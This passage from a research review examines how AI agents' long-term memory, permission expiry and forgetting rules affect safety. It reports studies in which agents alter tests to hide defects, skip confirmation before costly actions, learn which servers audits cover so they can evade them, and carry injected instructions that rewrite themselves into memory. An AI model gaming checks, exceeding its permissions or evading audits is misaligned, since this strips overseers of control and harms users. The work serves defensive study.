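The table shows the average results for structured records across the three kinds of work.

| How the writer kept its memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Updated it after each batch of messages | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Updated it, and rebuilt it from the full history every three batches | 4.3% | 96.0% |
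| Updated it under an instruction to record only an approver's grants | 13.5% | 92.2% |

Rebuilding worked best among the methods for keeping a memory up to date with new messages, although the writer had to read up to three times as much text. The rebuild also has to come at the right time. In a small purchasing test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

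A memory can be rebuilt only from messages that still exist. If the message that withdrew the coffee permission has expired but a later one still mentions the old terms, a rebuild will restore the permission. An operator should keep every message that grants, changes or withdraws a permission for at least as long as that permission could be in force.

Telling writers to record only an approver's grants helped in purchasing and trading, but in security it raised unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4%. It made writers produce more malformed updates, including updates that should have withdrawn permissions. Cerruti and colleagues could not explain why.

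Two stricter defences blocked much of the legitimate work. The first kept a permission only if every message it cited came from somebody entitled to grant it. This filter cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but agents carried out only 53.2% of legitimate requests, down from 93.1%, because it rejected valid grants that also cited a colleague. In the second, the writer extracted only the changes from each batch, and ordinary code maintained the list of permissions. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but the share of legitimate requests carried out fell from 93.0% to 68.6%, mainly because the writer missed some grants.

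Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the share of requests that are forbidden. EAL-Bench uses equal numbers of permitted and forbidden requests. If only 5 requests in 100 are forbidden, the source filter prevents about 0.8 wrong actions and blocks about 38 legitimate ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong action is at least about 47 times as harmful as a blocked legitimate request.

### One entry for a grant and its amendments

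The simplest protection against the TableWorks failure is to store a grant and its amendments as one entry. Any search that finds the permission then also finds its limits, and the two can't expire separately. After 10 June, the entry would read: "The buyer may order lunches from TableWorks, up to $6,000. Granted 1 June by the approver. Coffee removed 10 June."

The last sentence gives the agent a reason to ignore a later message that repeats the old terms, so it is useful even though the entry already covers only lunches. Cerruti and colleagues generated purchasing histories that differed only in how often somebody restated a superseded permission. The memory wrongly permitted 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four.

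A fixed format doesn't prevent errors by itself. In EAL-Bench, agents carried out 27.7% of unauthorised requests when they had structured records that the writer updated batch by batch, and 14.9% when they had free text. But ordinary code can check structured records, for example by rejecting an edit that raises the spending limit without a message from the approver.

In a store like Google's Memory Bank, an edit can renew the whole entry. If everything is kept in one entry, narrowing the grant on 10 June would extend the lunch permission too. The grant needs its own date, which changes only when the approver confirms the permission again.

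The agent's own actions are not evidence of permission either. In one experiment, Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history after each request, recording the executor's decision. Writers created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. Refresh on use makes a similar mistake by treating the agent's use of a permission as the approver's renewal of it.

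A limit that applies only to one grant can be stored in the same entry as that grant. But Dana's ban on restarts during quarter-end billing should also apply if somebody else later allows restarts. The agent should list the ban in the restart grant and also store it separately as a prohibition, so that deleting the grant doesn't delete the ban.

### A maximum age for grants

A grant should have a maximum age, counted from the day the approver gave it. When the grant expires, the agent asks the approver again, and approval starts a new grant.

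The right maximum age depends on four quantities. Let K be the cost of asking again, E the cost of acting on a permission that the approver would no longer give, u the number of uses per day, and L the average time before the approver's view changes without anyone telling the agent. If the agent asks every M days, asking costs K/M per day. As long as M is much shorter than L, a share of about M/(2L) of the uses comes after an unreported change, so mistakes cost about u × E × M/(2L) per day. The total is lowest at

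M = √(2KL/(uE)).

For the lunches, suppose asking takes five minutes, the terms change about once a year, the agent orders weekly, and a wrong order takes half an hour to sort out. The formula gives 29 days. For the payment service, suppose asking takes one minute, Dana's view changes every 180 days on average, the agent restarts the service weekly, and a wrong restart creates ten hours of work. The formula gives two days, which is less than the time between restarts, so the agent should ask every time or check a live source.

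A time limit protects less against a fast agent, because one agent may place five orders in 24 hours and another five thousand. Ding and colleagues describe a formal result that uses a count of actions to limit how many an agent can take after a revocation, whatever its speed. An operator can apply the same idea by letting a grant end after 30 days or 10 orders, whichever comes first.

Few systems do this. Only 72 of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey address authority, meaning what permits a record to influence an action. The mechanisms they found can grant and check a permission, but almost none can withdraw it while the agent is running, let it expire, or later establish whether it was still in force when the agent acted. They also found almost no work on making access tokens, the credentials that let software use a service, expire with age. The survey covers a selection of the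 literature, so its counts are approximate, but operators who buy a memory product should expect to build a maximum age for grants separately.

### How long prohibitions and revocations must last

A prohibition must last at least as long as every grant it limits. If an agent may spend a catering budget until 30 September, but not on alcohol, the ban on alcohol has to run until then too, and renewing the budget has to extend the ban. Without a maximum age for grants, the software would have no date on which it could safely drop the prohibition.

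A standing prohibition should not expire automatically. It ends when the person who issued it lifts it or when an end date they gave has passed. A ban "until the migration is finished" has an end condition but no date, so the agent should ask whether the migration is finished before treating the ban as over.

Some permanent prohibitions will be obsolete and will block useful work, as the outdated discount warning did in Nakayashiki's experiment. The better remedy is to send old prohibitions to the people who issued them, perhaps twice a year, and ask which still apply. If nobody answers, the prohibition stays, and the agent misses an opportunity but doesn't take a forbidden action.

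A revocation has to last longer than every copy of the grant it cancels, including copies in chat logs, summaries and backups. If the revocation expires first, the agent can read a remaining copy and save the grant again as if it were new.

Keeping the revocation helps only if the old grant also stays out of the prompt. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems by loading them with a revoked policy and its replacement, then asking an ordinary question. An agent used the search results to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy required only one reviewer for a software release. Two systems, Graphiti in its default configuration and Mem0 with its default filter switched off, returned the revoked policy even though they had marked it as revoked. In every scenario the search ranked the revoked policy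 above its replacement.

With these two systems, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. They never took it when the search left out entries marked as revoked. An instruction to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the prompt contained both policies but not the mark showing which one was superseded. A check on the chosen action lowered it only to 18.1%, even though the check had the revoked text for comparison. Rates for the nine models ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, with no link to the models' general ability. The stronger models released since then would lack the same information.

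The filter works only if the store has recorded the revocation. When Shen and colleagues gave the systems the new policy as plain text, Graphiti marked the old one as revoked in four of the nine scenarios. Zep's community edition did so in six but didn't pass the mark on to the application. The other three systems never marked the old policy and kept both. A revocation that arrives as a chat message may therefore have no effect, so the operator should enter it through an explicit operation that closes the old entry.

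Shen and colleagues also built a guard that compares search results and withholds the older of two conflicting entries. An early version guessed which entry was older from the order of the results. With a store that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both entries and reports the conflict when it can't tell which is older. Even a good filter needs a reliable date on every grant, amendment and revocation.

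### Grants that depend on other grants

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies what a system must retain for later revocations to take proper effect. In its opening example, an organisation lets Agent 1 export data, and Agent 1 passes the permission on to Agent 2. In a second version, the organisation has also given Agent 2 the permission directly. A list of current permissions is the same in both versions, since both agents may export. But when the organisation revokes Agent 1's grant, Agent 2 must stop in the first version, because its permission came only through Agent 1, and may continue in the second.

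The agent therefore needs to know who granted which permission to whom, for how long, and which other grant it depends on. Choi and colleagues prove that a list of current permissions leaves out much of this information. Suppose an organisation grants a permission to the first of N people or agents, and each grants it to the next. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants that skip part of this chain. Adding any of them changes nobody's current access, but each could determine whether somebody keeps access after a later revocation. At least 2^(N(N − 1)/2) different sets of grants therefore produce the same list of current permissions, which is eight sets for three people.

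These records take up so little space that saving storage is no reason to expire them. When a revocation removes only the grant it names, exact tracking among N people needs about N² bits for each permission, compared with about N bits if nobody can revoke anything. For 20 people, the larger figure is about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, plus any names and dates the operator keeps.

If an expiry rule removes a grant but keeps another that depends on it, the agent cannot tell whether the remaining grant is still valid. A grant that somebody passes on should expire no later than the grant it came from, which is also a condition in Choi and colleagues' test system.

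Choi and colleagues also had two open models, Qwen and Gemma, maintain a record of permissions in a limited memory. The test included direct revocations, revocations that ended dependent grants, and grants that expired. Each case was a pair of histories with opposite correct answers, and a model had to get both right to solve the pair. Given an exact record, Qwen solved 94 of 96 pairs and Gemma solved 88. Using the memories they wrote themselves, they solved 57 and 61, although the exact record would have fit within the memory limit.

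In the 32 pairs with dependent grants, all of Gemma's memories failed a dependency check, for example because a memory included a grant but not the one it came from. In 30 of the 32 pairs with end dates, its memories contained enough information for the right decisions, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. Comparing a stored end date with today's date is better left to ordinary code.

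### Checking the live permission system

The safest place to check whether a permission is still current is the system that enforces it, such as a server's access settings or a company's purchasing software. The agent, or preferably the software around it, should check there just before acting. A revocation then takes effect immediately, even if the agent's memory still records the permission.

Choi and colleagues tested two ways of using a trusted record of permissions, each in a separate set of 128 runs. In one set the agent's decision was final, and in the other a gate compared each proposed action with the record and blocked anything unauthorised. The agent attempted eight unauthorised actions in each set, so the gate didn't improve its judgement. All eight went through without the gate, and none did with it.

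Somebody may also withdraw a permission after it is checked, for example between an approver accepting an order in the morning and the agent placing it in the evening. Ding and colleagues describe a method that checks the conditions again at execution and refuses if they have changed. Another method covers agents that start other agents. Agents further down the chain lose their authority within a fixed time after the parent stops responding, so they can't continue for days on a grant from an operator who has shut the parent down.

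Live systems often don't contain everything that people have said. For example, a server may allow a restart at any time, while Dana's ban on restarts during billing exists only in a chat. Where a live system exists, the agent should use its memory only to refuse actions that the system would allow, not to permit actions that the system refuses. A stale grant then does no harm, and a stale prohibition leads the agent to ask whether it still applies. Operators should move important prohibitions into the live system, because an agent may break a rule even when it remembers it. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time even when they had recalled it.

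If no live system covers an action, the agent has to rely on the stored grant and its maximum age, and ask the approver. Often, though, the operator can restrict the agent's access. If Yue's agent had used a login that could read emails but not delete them, the messages would have survived even though the agent lost the instruction.

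## Whether forgetting limits risky self-knowledge and strategies

Checking facts and expiring permissions doesn't solve the problem posed by two of the deployment agent's entries. On 11 March the agent recorded that the nightly audit covers only the production servers. On 13 March it recorded that a release goes through if the agent reruns the integration tests without the slow ones. Both statements may stay true for years, and neither is a permission that somebody could withdraw. The reason to remove them is what the agent might do with them.

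### The case against letting an agent remember itself

DeChant argues that memories of its own actions could help an agent deceive people. An agent can deny a single action without any memory, but to keep up a false account for weeks it has to know both what it did and what it has already reported. DeChant cites an experiment that put GPT-4 under pressure to act illegally in a simulation. The model deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad for its reasoning. The experiment is weak evidence about stored memories, because a scratchpad that lasts for one task is only a rough substitute for weeks of memory.

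Memory could also improve an agent's situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether somebody is testing it. A model learns about the world in general from its training, but it can discover some of its own abilities and limits only by acting and remembering the result. DeChant worries that an agent could learn patterns in the timing or content of safety audits and so evade them. The entry about the nightly audit records such a pattern.

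A memory can be risky even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In another of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. When it is later asked to bake cookies, the robot tries to do the same, because it didn't understand that the owner needed the neighbour's permission to go in. The memory is accurate but lacks the condition that made the action acceptable. The note about skipping the slow tests may have the same defect if those tests were irrelevant to that day's release.

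DeChant adds that people can control an agent's access to its own history better than its access to most other information. Methods for removing knowledge from a model's weights are unreliable, and an agent with internet access can look up whatever its training left out, but no public website describes what one particular agent did last week. The argument is weaker for an agent that works inside a company. The deployment agent can probably read the version-control history, the build logs and the ticket system, which together record most of what it has done.

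DeChant proposes four principles for building such memories:

1. People should be able to interpret them.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. Their format should let people isolate them and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit them.

The principles do not include automatic expiry. The closest is the user's power to delete, but a user deletes a particular memory for a reason, while an expiry rule ignores what an entry contains. The ban on agents editing their memories conflicts with current practice, since most agents write their own notes. The ban also matters for expiry, because an agent that can rewrite an entry may be able to give it a new date.

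Expiry can also remove memories that help people monitor an agent. If a rule deletes the only record of the 11 March rollback, an investigator in June can't see it either. The agent and the people who oversee it therefore need separate rules. A log that the agent can't read can keep the record for a year, while the agent's own store keeps it for a month or never receives it.

### What the argument for expiry assumes

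The argument for expiry is simple. Risky knowledge builds up over time, so deleting entries after a fixed period should keep the agent from gathering much of it. This works only if four things are true:

- The risk comes from many entries gathered over time, and a single entry is harmless.
- The knowledge builds up in the store that the rule covers.
- The rule removes entries faster than the agent relearns them.
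- Using an entry does not keep it alive.

All four conditions can hold at once for some kinds of knowledge, such as the timing of infrequent audits, but most of them do not hold for the shortcuts that an agent uses every week.

### When one entry is enough

An agent needs several observations to learn when audits happen. Suppose it saves one entry for each safety audit and deletes each entry after 28 days. If the audits are 30 days apart, the store never holds more than one entry, and a single date doesn't reveal the interval. If the audits are weekly, the store holds four, which is enough to predict the next audit. In general, the agent never has two audits in memory at once if the maximum age of an entry is no longer than the gap between audits.

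This count assumes that each date exists only in its own entry. Suppose the agent records an audit on 31 March and, on 20 April, writes a summary of the month's work that mentions it. The original entry expires on 28 April, but the summary is ten days old and still stored at the next audit on 30 April. The agent then has both dates and can work out the interval.

Choosing audit dates at random is a better remedy. If random audits averaged one every 30 days, a store with a 28-day limit would hold two or more audit dates about 24% of the time. But the agent couldn't use them to predict the next audit, however long it kept them.

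An agent can learn what an audit covers from one look at the audit's settings. Strategies can also take hold quickly. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents legitimate repairs in which the code was correct and locked but a test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The agents kept notes on this work, and a typical note was to update the test whenever it disagreed with the locked code.

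Liang and colleagues then tested the reverse situation in 50 cases where the locked code was broken and the test was right. In one, a permission check gave administrator rights to an unknown role. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. The table shows how often agents instead changed the test so it no longer caught the defect, by the number of repair sessions their notes covered.

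| Model | No memory | 1 session | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 15 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

For the two Sonnet models, one harmless session was enough to make the agent hide more than half of the defects. Opus 4.7 needed more than one session, so accumulation mattered for that model. Fable 5, the strongest of the five, hardly changed, but its safety classifier ended many sessions early, which lowers its figures somewhat. Each result rests on only six notes per model, so the drop for Opus 4.8 between ten and fifteen sessions may be chance.

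The notes were also new when they caused the damage, so a lifetime of 28 days, or even a few days, would not have removed them in time.

A single remark from a user can have the same effect. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues had users tell an agent not to ask for confirmation during a small clean-up, such as deleting an old file. The agent wrote a note about it and later faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes. With the note, Sonnet 4.6 took an unsafe action without asking in 79% of the everyday tasks, compared with 0.4% without memory. The rate with a note was 16% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5. In one example, Sonnet 4.6 sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account.

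A model that judged 599 of the notes rated 93% as broader than the user's instruction. Notes rated fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest, so careful wording doesn't fully solve the problem. Liang and colleagues suggest storing each memory with its scope, asking the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action, and training models to treat preferences as evidence when the stakes are high. They don't propose expiry. They built the scenarios to provoke the failure, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

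An agent's behaviour can also change abruptly after a long stable period. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that remembered its past cases and their ratings. The rate of unsafe responses was steady until round 60, when it suddenly rose. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund some time after round 50 and received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. An expiry rule would eventually have deleted the record of that refund, but by then the agent would have had newer, highly rated refunds to learn from.

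### Knowledge outside the rule's reach

An expiry rule applies to one store, but copies of an entry can survive elsewhere, as the deletion tests by Ameur and colleagues showed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also lists shared stores, audit records and lessons the agent has drawn from its experience as places where copies can remain. If the entry about the nightly audit expires but a weekly summary repeats its second sentence, the agent still knows where nobody is looking. The rule doesn't cover notes that an agent leaves for other agents in shared files or on a message board.

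The audit's schedule and the list of servers it covers are probably in a configuration file. If the agent can read that file, it can still find this information after its note is deleted, so an operator who wants to withhold it has to restrict access to the file. DeChant's point about easy withholding therefore depends on access controls at least as much as on memory settings.

The format of a store can also make entries hard to expire. OpenClaw and similar agents keep their memory in plain text files that they read and edit directly. Unless each entry has its own date, software can only use the date the whole file last changed, so adding one entry would restart the expiry period for all the others.

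### How quickly deleted strategies come back

Deleting a strategy helps only until the agent finds it again. Suppose an entry lasts T days and the agent takes d days after the deletion to rediscover the strategy and save it. The agent then goes through a cycle of T + d days and knows the strategy for T of them, so the share of time it knows the strategy is

T/(T + d).

With a lifetime of 28 days, the share is 80% if relearning takes 7 days and 12% if it takes 200 days. These figures are illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured the relearning time d for a working agent.

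The experiment on broken safeguards gives some idea of how short d can be. If agents had to repair an outdated test once a week, one running Sonnet 5 could pick up the habit again within a week or so, while one running Opus 4.7 would need at most five sessions, or 35 days. If memories expired after 28 days, the Sonnet agent would have the habit about 80% of the time and the Opus agent at least 44% of the time.

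Shortening the lifetime works poorly against a strategy that the agent relearns quickly. To keep the share below 10%, T has to be less than d/9. For a strategy that takes 200 days to relearn, this allows a practical lifetime of 22 days. For one that takes a week, it allows less than 19 hours, which would defeat the purpose of having a memory. The agent may also repeat the risky behavior each time it relearns the strategy, which with T = 28 and d = 7 is about ten times a year.

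Lengthening the relearning time, d, is more effective than shortening the memory's lifetime. Halving the lifetime from 28 days to 14 lowers the share from 80% to 67%, but raising d from 7 days to 28 lowers it to 50%. The deployment agent rediscovers its shortcut quickly because the integration tests keep timing out and releases without them keep succeeding. If the operators speed up the tests, or block any release that hasn't passed all of them, the shortcut stops being useful and the agent has no reason to save it again.

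Agents become unsafe faster when users reward risky behaviour. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran agents through three rounds of similar tasks, starting with a memory that mixed sound and misleading entries. In one version, simulated users praised responses that took shortcuts and complained about safe ones that inconvenienced them. On tasks with software tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's failure rate rose from 73.5% in the first round to 94.0% in the third. Without this feedback, it rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The agents stored each response, so the bias built up within three rounds.

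The first-round rates were already high because Xie and colleagues had put misleading entries in the memory, and a control group without memory was safer. The researchers also gave the agents safety guidelines and a tool for correcting their memories. For Qwen3-235B, another open model, this cut the third-round failure rate from 76.9% to 16.7% on question-and-answer tasks, but only from 83.1% to 70.0% on tool tasks. False statements thus seem easier to correct than procedures that appear to work, and most risky strategies are procedures.

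*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes Bemula, a benchmark whose measures include relearning. But Bemula tests cases where the user asks the agent to forget something. When an entry expires, the agent receives no such request, so it has no reason to avoid learning the same information again.

### Why use favours risky strategies

Refresh on use protects the entries that an agent reads often, and the agent tends to read the strategies that get results. Over time, this selects for those strategies. If an agent saves several ways of doing a job and keeps reusing the fastest one, each reuse restarts that entry's expiry clock, while the others go unread and expire.

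"Gets results" here means results the agent can observe, such as a release that goes through or a high rating from a customer. A shortcut often does better than a careful procedure on this measure, because the harm appears later or falls on somebody else. Suppose the deployment agent has one entry about skipping the slow tests and another about running the full set overnight. If it uses the shortcut at each release and never reads the other entry, the careful procedure is deleted after 28 days without use, leaving only the shortcut in the store.

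The effect on lifetimes can be large. If an agent uses an entry at random times, on average once every g days, and the entry expires after T days without use, its average life is

g × (exp(T/g) − 1).

As an illustration, the table applies this formula with T = 28 days.

| Average time between uses | Average life with refresh on use | Life with a 28-day maximum age |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 375 days | 28 days |
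| 30 days | 46 days | 28 days |
| 180 days | 30 days | 28 days |

A shortcut that the agent uses about once a week lasts more than a year on average. If the agent uses it every Monday, it never expires. A warning that the agent needs twice a year lasts about a month under either rule. The store therefore has a 28-day memory only for things the agent seldom does, though the operator may think this limit applies to everything.

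Decay schedules have the same bias if each retrieval restarts the clock or increases the entry's strength, as in MemoryBank. Even a schedule meant for safety can have it. Lam and colleagues list the reinforcement of poor workflows among the dangers of agent memory, but their decay formula measures time since the last successful retrieval. A retrieval counts as successful if the entry is found, regardless of what happens afterwards, so a poor workflow that the agent retrieves at each release would keep a high score.

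Of the rules so far, only a maximum age limits how long a popular strategy can last, and even that fails if the agent can save the strategy again as a new entry. For example, an agent that writes a short report after each release may record the shortcut every time, so the store always has a fresh copy. The strict rule for derived entries, which gives each one the earliest expiry date among its sources, prevents this if the software applies it to every entry the agent writes with the old one in its prompt. The rule also makes some harmless entries expire early, which is easiest to justify for strategies and self-knowledge. If the agent loses the strategy entirely and then rediscovers it by itself, the new entry should get a new date, and the formula T/(T + d) applies.

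Research on attacks offers a parallel. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious instructions that an agent picks up from a web page and stores in its memory. In a memory that drops its oldest content when it is full, ordinary malicious instructions disappeared as new content arrived. But instructions that made the agent write them into memory again remained in every round of the test, because there was always a recent copy.

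A strategy that the agent records after each success survives in much the same way, although no attacker is involved. But the attackers designed their text to make the agent copy it, whereas an agent copies an ordinary strategy only if it seems worth saving. Rewriting the memory as short lessons also removed many of the malicious instructions because they looked like noise, while such a summary would tend to keep a useful shortcut.

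### What experiments show about growing memories

Comparing an agent with and without its memory shows the most a forgetting rule could improve its safety. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws strategies from its past attempts, running on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. Before it had any strategies, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of fixing ordinary software bugs, with the resulting strategies in its prompt, it refused only 54.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

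Those strategies came from legitimate work, so a reviewer checking them one by one might not find any that looked dangerous. Three rounds of bug fixing can also take only a few days, in which case a 28-day rule would have removed nothing.

Shao and colleagues then told the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it had to make its own decisions. The refusal rate rose to 66.9%, recovering about a quarter of the earlier drop. They also tested the instruction in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, where the memory contained actions that had earned good feedback. Without memory, none of the models chose actions that went against the interests of the user or the company. With memory, they did so in 71.8% of cases on average, and the instruction lowered this to 51.4%.

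The best evidence on the effect of accumulating memories comes from *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Counting an agent's mistakes over time can mislead, because its work may become more sensitive. With Enron emails from the period before the company's collapse, for example, violations rose even for an agent that had no memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore gave agents the same 40 test requests after every 200 interactions, and kept the tests out of memory. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory made it, the same model without memory did not, and the unsafe content came from a stored entry.

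The agents were assistants in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar's office and the Enron mailboxes. In the two simulated offices, violation rates rose to about 30% to 50% as the history grew for systems that searched all of it. The rate for a system that kept only the most recent items stayed roughly flat, often at 10% to 20%. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the upward trend for most systems, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order.

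This result supports forgetting, since the system with the flattest curve dropped old items. But that system also kept a fixed number of items, whatever their age, and put all of them into the prompt without searching for relevant ones. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations rose fastest in systems that searched widely and often retrieved summaries. They did not associate the trend with how much a system forgot. MemTree, which loses part of its old entries when it merges them into summaries, had one of the largest increases. Narrowing the search might therefore bring much of the benefit without deleting anything.

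The figures also overstate the risk. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose test requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run, and the model that judged the responses flagged many that human reviewers considered safe. These errors did not depend on the length of the history, so they raise the rates but don't change the trend. Most of the violations were leaks of one person's data to another, outdated facts or unauthorised promises, and had little to do with knowledge about audits or strategies for getting around checks.

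A second experiment tested something closer to a strategy. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents on OpenClaw and SecLaw, a similar platform, 20 routine programming jobs that the agent had earlier described in a note to itself. Following the note exposed passwords or other credentials. The researchers kept the note the same but increased the unrelated, harmless material around it from nothing to 20,000 tokens. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed credentials more often as this material grew, and none ever pointed out the problem. The exposure rate rose fastest with Haiku 4.5 and changed least with Opus 4.6.

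The experiment suggests that removing old, harmless entries may make an agent more careful about the risky ones that remain, a benefit the usual argument for expiry leaves out. A long memory may draw the model's attention away from its safety instructions, or many routine entries about settings and services may make handling credentials seem normal. An operator could also get this benefit by loading fewer entries into the prompt, without deleting any.

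### The missing comparison

No experiment appears to have compared the same agent's risky actions with and without an expiry rule. The closest experiments test memory entries planted by an attacker or researcher. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) tests a memory system on 1,118 entries, of which 409 were malicious. When the researchers switched off the component that folds away finished branches and suppresses entries, all the malicious entries stayed active. When they instead switched off only the scores that rank entries by value, almost none stayed active, but attacks succeeded more often than with the full system. Suppression mattered in this test, but the system used more than age to choose which entries to suppress.

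Time alone may do little against planted memories. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) tested gaps of zero, three and six harmless turns between a planted memory and the question that triggered it. In one system the attack succeeded between 45% and 65% of the time, with no steady decline as the gap grew, and in another it became more effective with longer gaps. The paper concludes that defenders should filter memories before saving them and not rely on recency decay. However, six turns is very short compared with a 28-day lifetime, so the test provides little evidence about expiry over weeks.

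*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a system that regularly tests an agent's memories and lowers the weight of those that look suspicious while preserving trusted ones. This avoids deleting good entries merely because they are old. The method probably works less well on strategies that the agent learned from its own successful work. Liang and colleagues point out that such cases contain no malicious content for filters to detect, since every interaction was harmless and the agent wrote the memory itself.

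An expiry rule can also make an agent less safe by deleting memories that help it resist attacks. In *The Envelope Layer* (2026), an attack succeeded 40.0% of the time against agents with no memory of it, 81.2% against agents given a memory of it succeeding earlier, and 6.2% against agents given a memory of it failing. If these rates carried over to memories of an agent's own experience, forgetting a successful attack would roughly halve the risk, while forgetting a failed one would make it more than six times as high.

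A rule based only on age deletes both risky strategies and warnings, so its effect on safety depends on which the store holds more of. Renewing a memory's expiry date each time the agent uses it favors risky strategies over warnings, because an agent keeps returning to what worked and rarely rereads a warning about something it no longer does.

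## Keeping the lessons worth keeping

If a retention rule deletes the migration lesson, the deployment agent may repeat the checkout outage the next time a release changes the database structure. Even if it notices the problem in time, it has to work out the right order again. It also has no record that such releases can go badly wrong, so it may not take extra care with them.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much stored lessons help an agent. In this system, a model judges whether each finished task succeeded and writes a few short lessons from it. Before the next task, a similarity search puts the most relevant lessons into the prompt. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on mock websites, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.8% of tasks with these lessons and 40.5% without memory, and its average number of steps per task fell from 9.7 to 8.3. On real software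 bugs, it fixed 38.8% with lessons and 34.2% without, and its average fell from 30.3 steps to 27.5.

ReasoningBank helped the agent more when it stored lessons from failures as well as successes. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the agent completed 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both. The last gap is only about six tasks, so its size is uncertain. Agent Workflow Memory, an older system that stores routines that worked, fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it also received failed attempts. Failures therefore seem to help only if the system draws lessons from them. ReasoningBank never deletes anything, so these figures don't measure the harm from losing old lessons.

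### The chance of surviving to the next use

Suppose an agent needs a lesson at random times, once every g days on average, and a rule deletes the lesson after T days without use. The lesson survives to its next use with probability 1 − exp(−T/g). With g = 120 and T = 28, this is 21%. The chance that it survives to the use after that is about 4%.

| Average time between needs | Chance of surviving to the next need | Repeated failures per year | Idle days to allow for 90% survival |
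|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 98% | 1.0 | 16 |
| 30 days | 61% | 4.8 | 69 |
| 120 days | 21% | 2.4 | 276 |
| 365 days | 7% | 0.9 | 840 |

The first three columns use a 28-day rule. The failures column is based on the assumption that the agent fails whenever the lesson is missing and then writes it down again.

Under the 28-day rule, mistakes that come up about once a month are repeated most, but rare failures are often the more serious ones, because people tend to fix a serious fault that returns every month. If a weekly mistake takes ten minutes to put right and a yearly one takes 40 hours, the rule wastes about ten minutes a year on the first and 37 hours on the second.

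Regular timing makes the problem worse. A lesson about closing the accounts is needed about every 90 days, so a 28-day rule always deletes it before its next use.

The formula also weakens the usual reason for deleting idle entries. If the need for a lesson arises at a constant rate, the agent is as likely to need it tomorrow after 27 idle days as on the first day. Idle time is informative only if the rate is unknown or the agent's work has changed.

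### Where deletion helped and where it hurt

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 1,200 to 2,392 tasks each. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one classified network attacks. The agents stored finished tasks rather than written lessons, and used the ones most similar to a new task as examples. They tended to copy what they retrieved, including the errors. When the hospital agent saved every result, its accuracy was 13.0%, below the 16.9% it reached with 100 fixed examples. When it saved only correct results, its accuracy rose to 38.9%.

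The experiment then added deletion. One rule removed records the agent had rarely retrieved recently. Another removed records it had retrieved several times with poor results. Either a coarse judge (a language model) or a strict one that had the right answers decided which results were good. The table shows the percentage of tasks done correctly.

| Deletion rule | Hospital, coarse | Hospital, strict | Driving, coarse | Driving, strict | Attacks, coarse | Attacks, strict |
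|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 38.9 | 37.0 | 50.9 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| Rarely retrieved | 30.3 | 39.0 | 36.4 | 50.9 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| Poor results | 32.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| Both rules | 29.5 | 42.9 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 63.5 |

Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents when the judge was strict. With the coarse judge, deletion hurt two of them, and the attack classifier fell well below the 60.3% it achieved with its fixed examples. A deployed agent has no correct answers to check against, so deleting records this way is safest where the outcome is easy to observe, such as whether a release broke the checkout.

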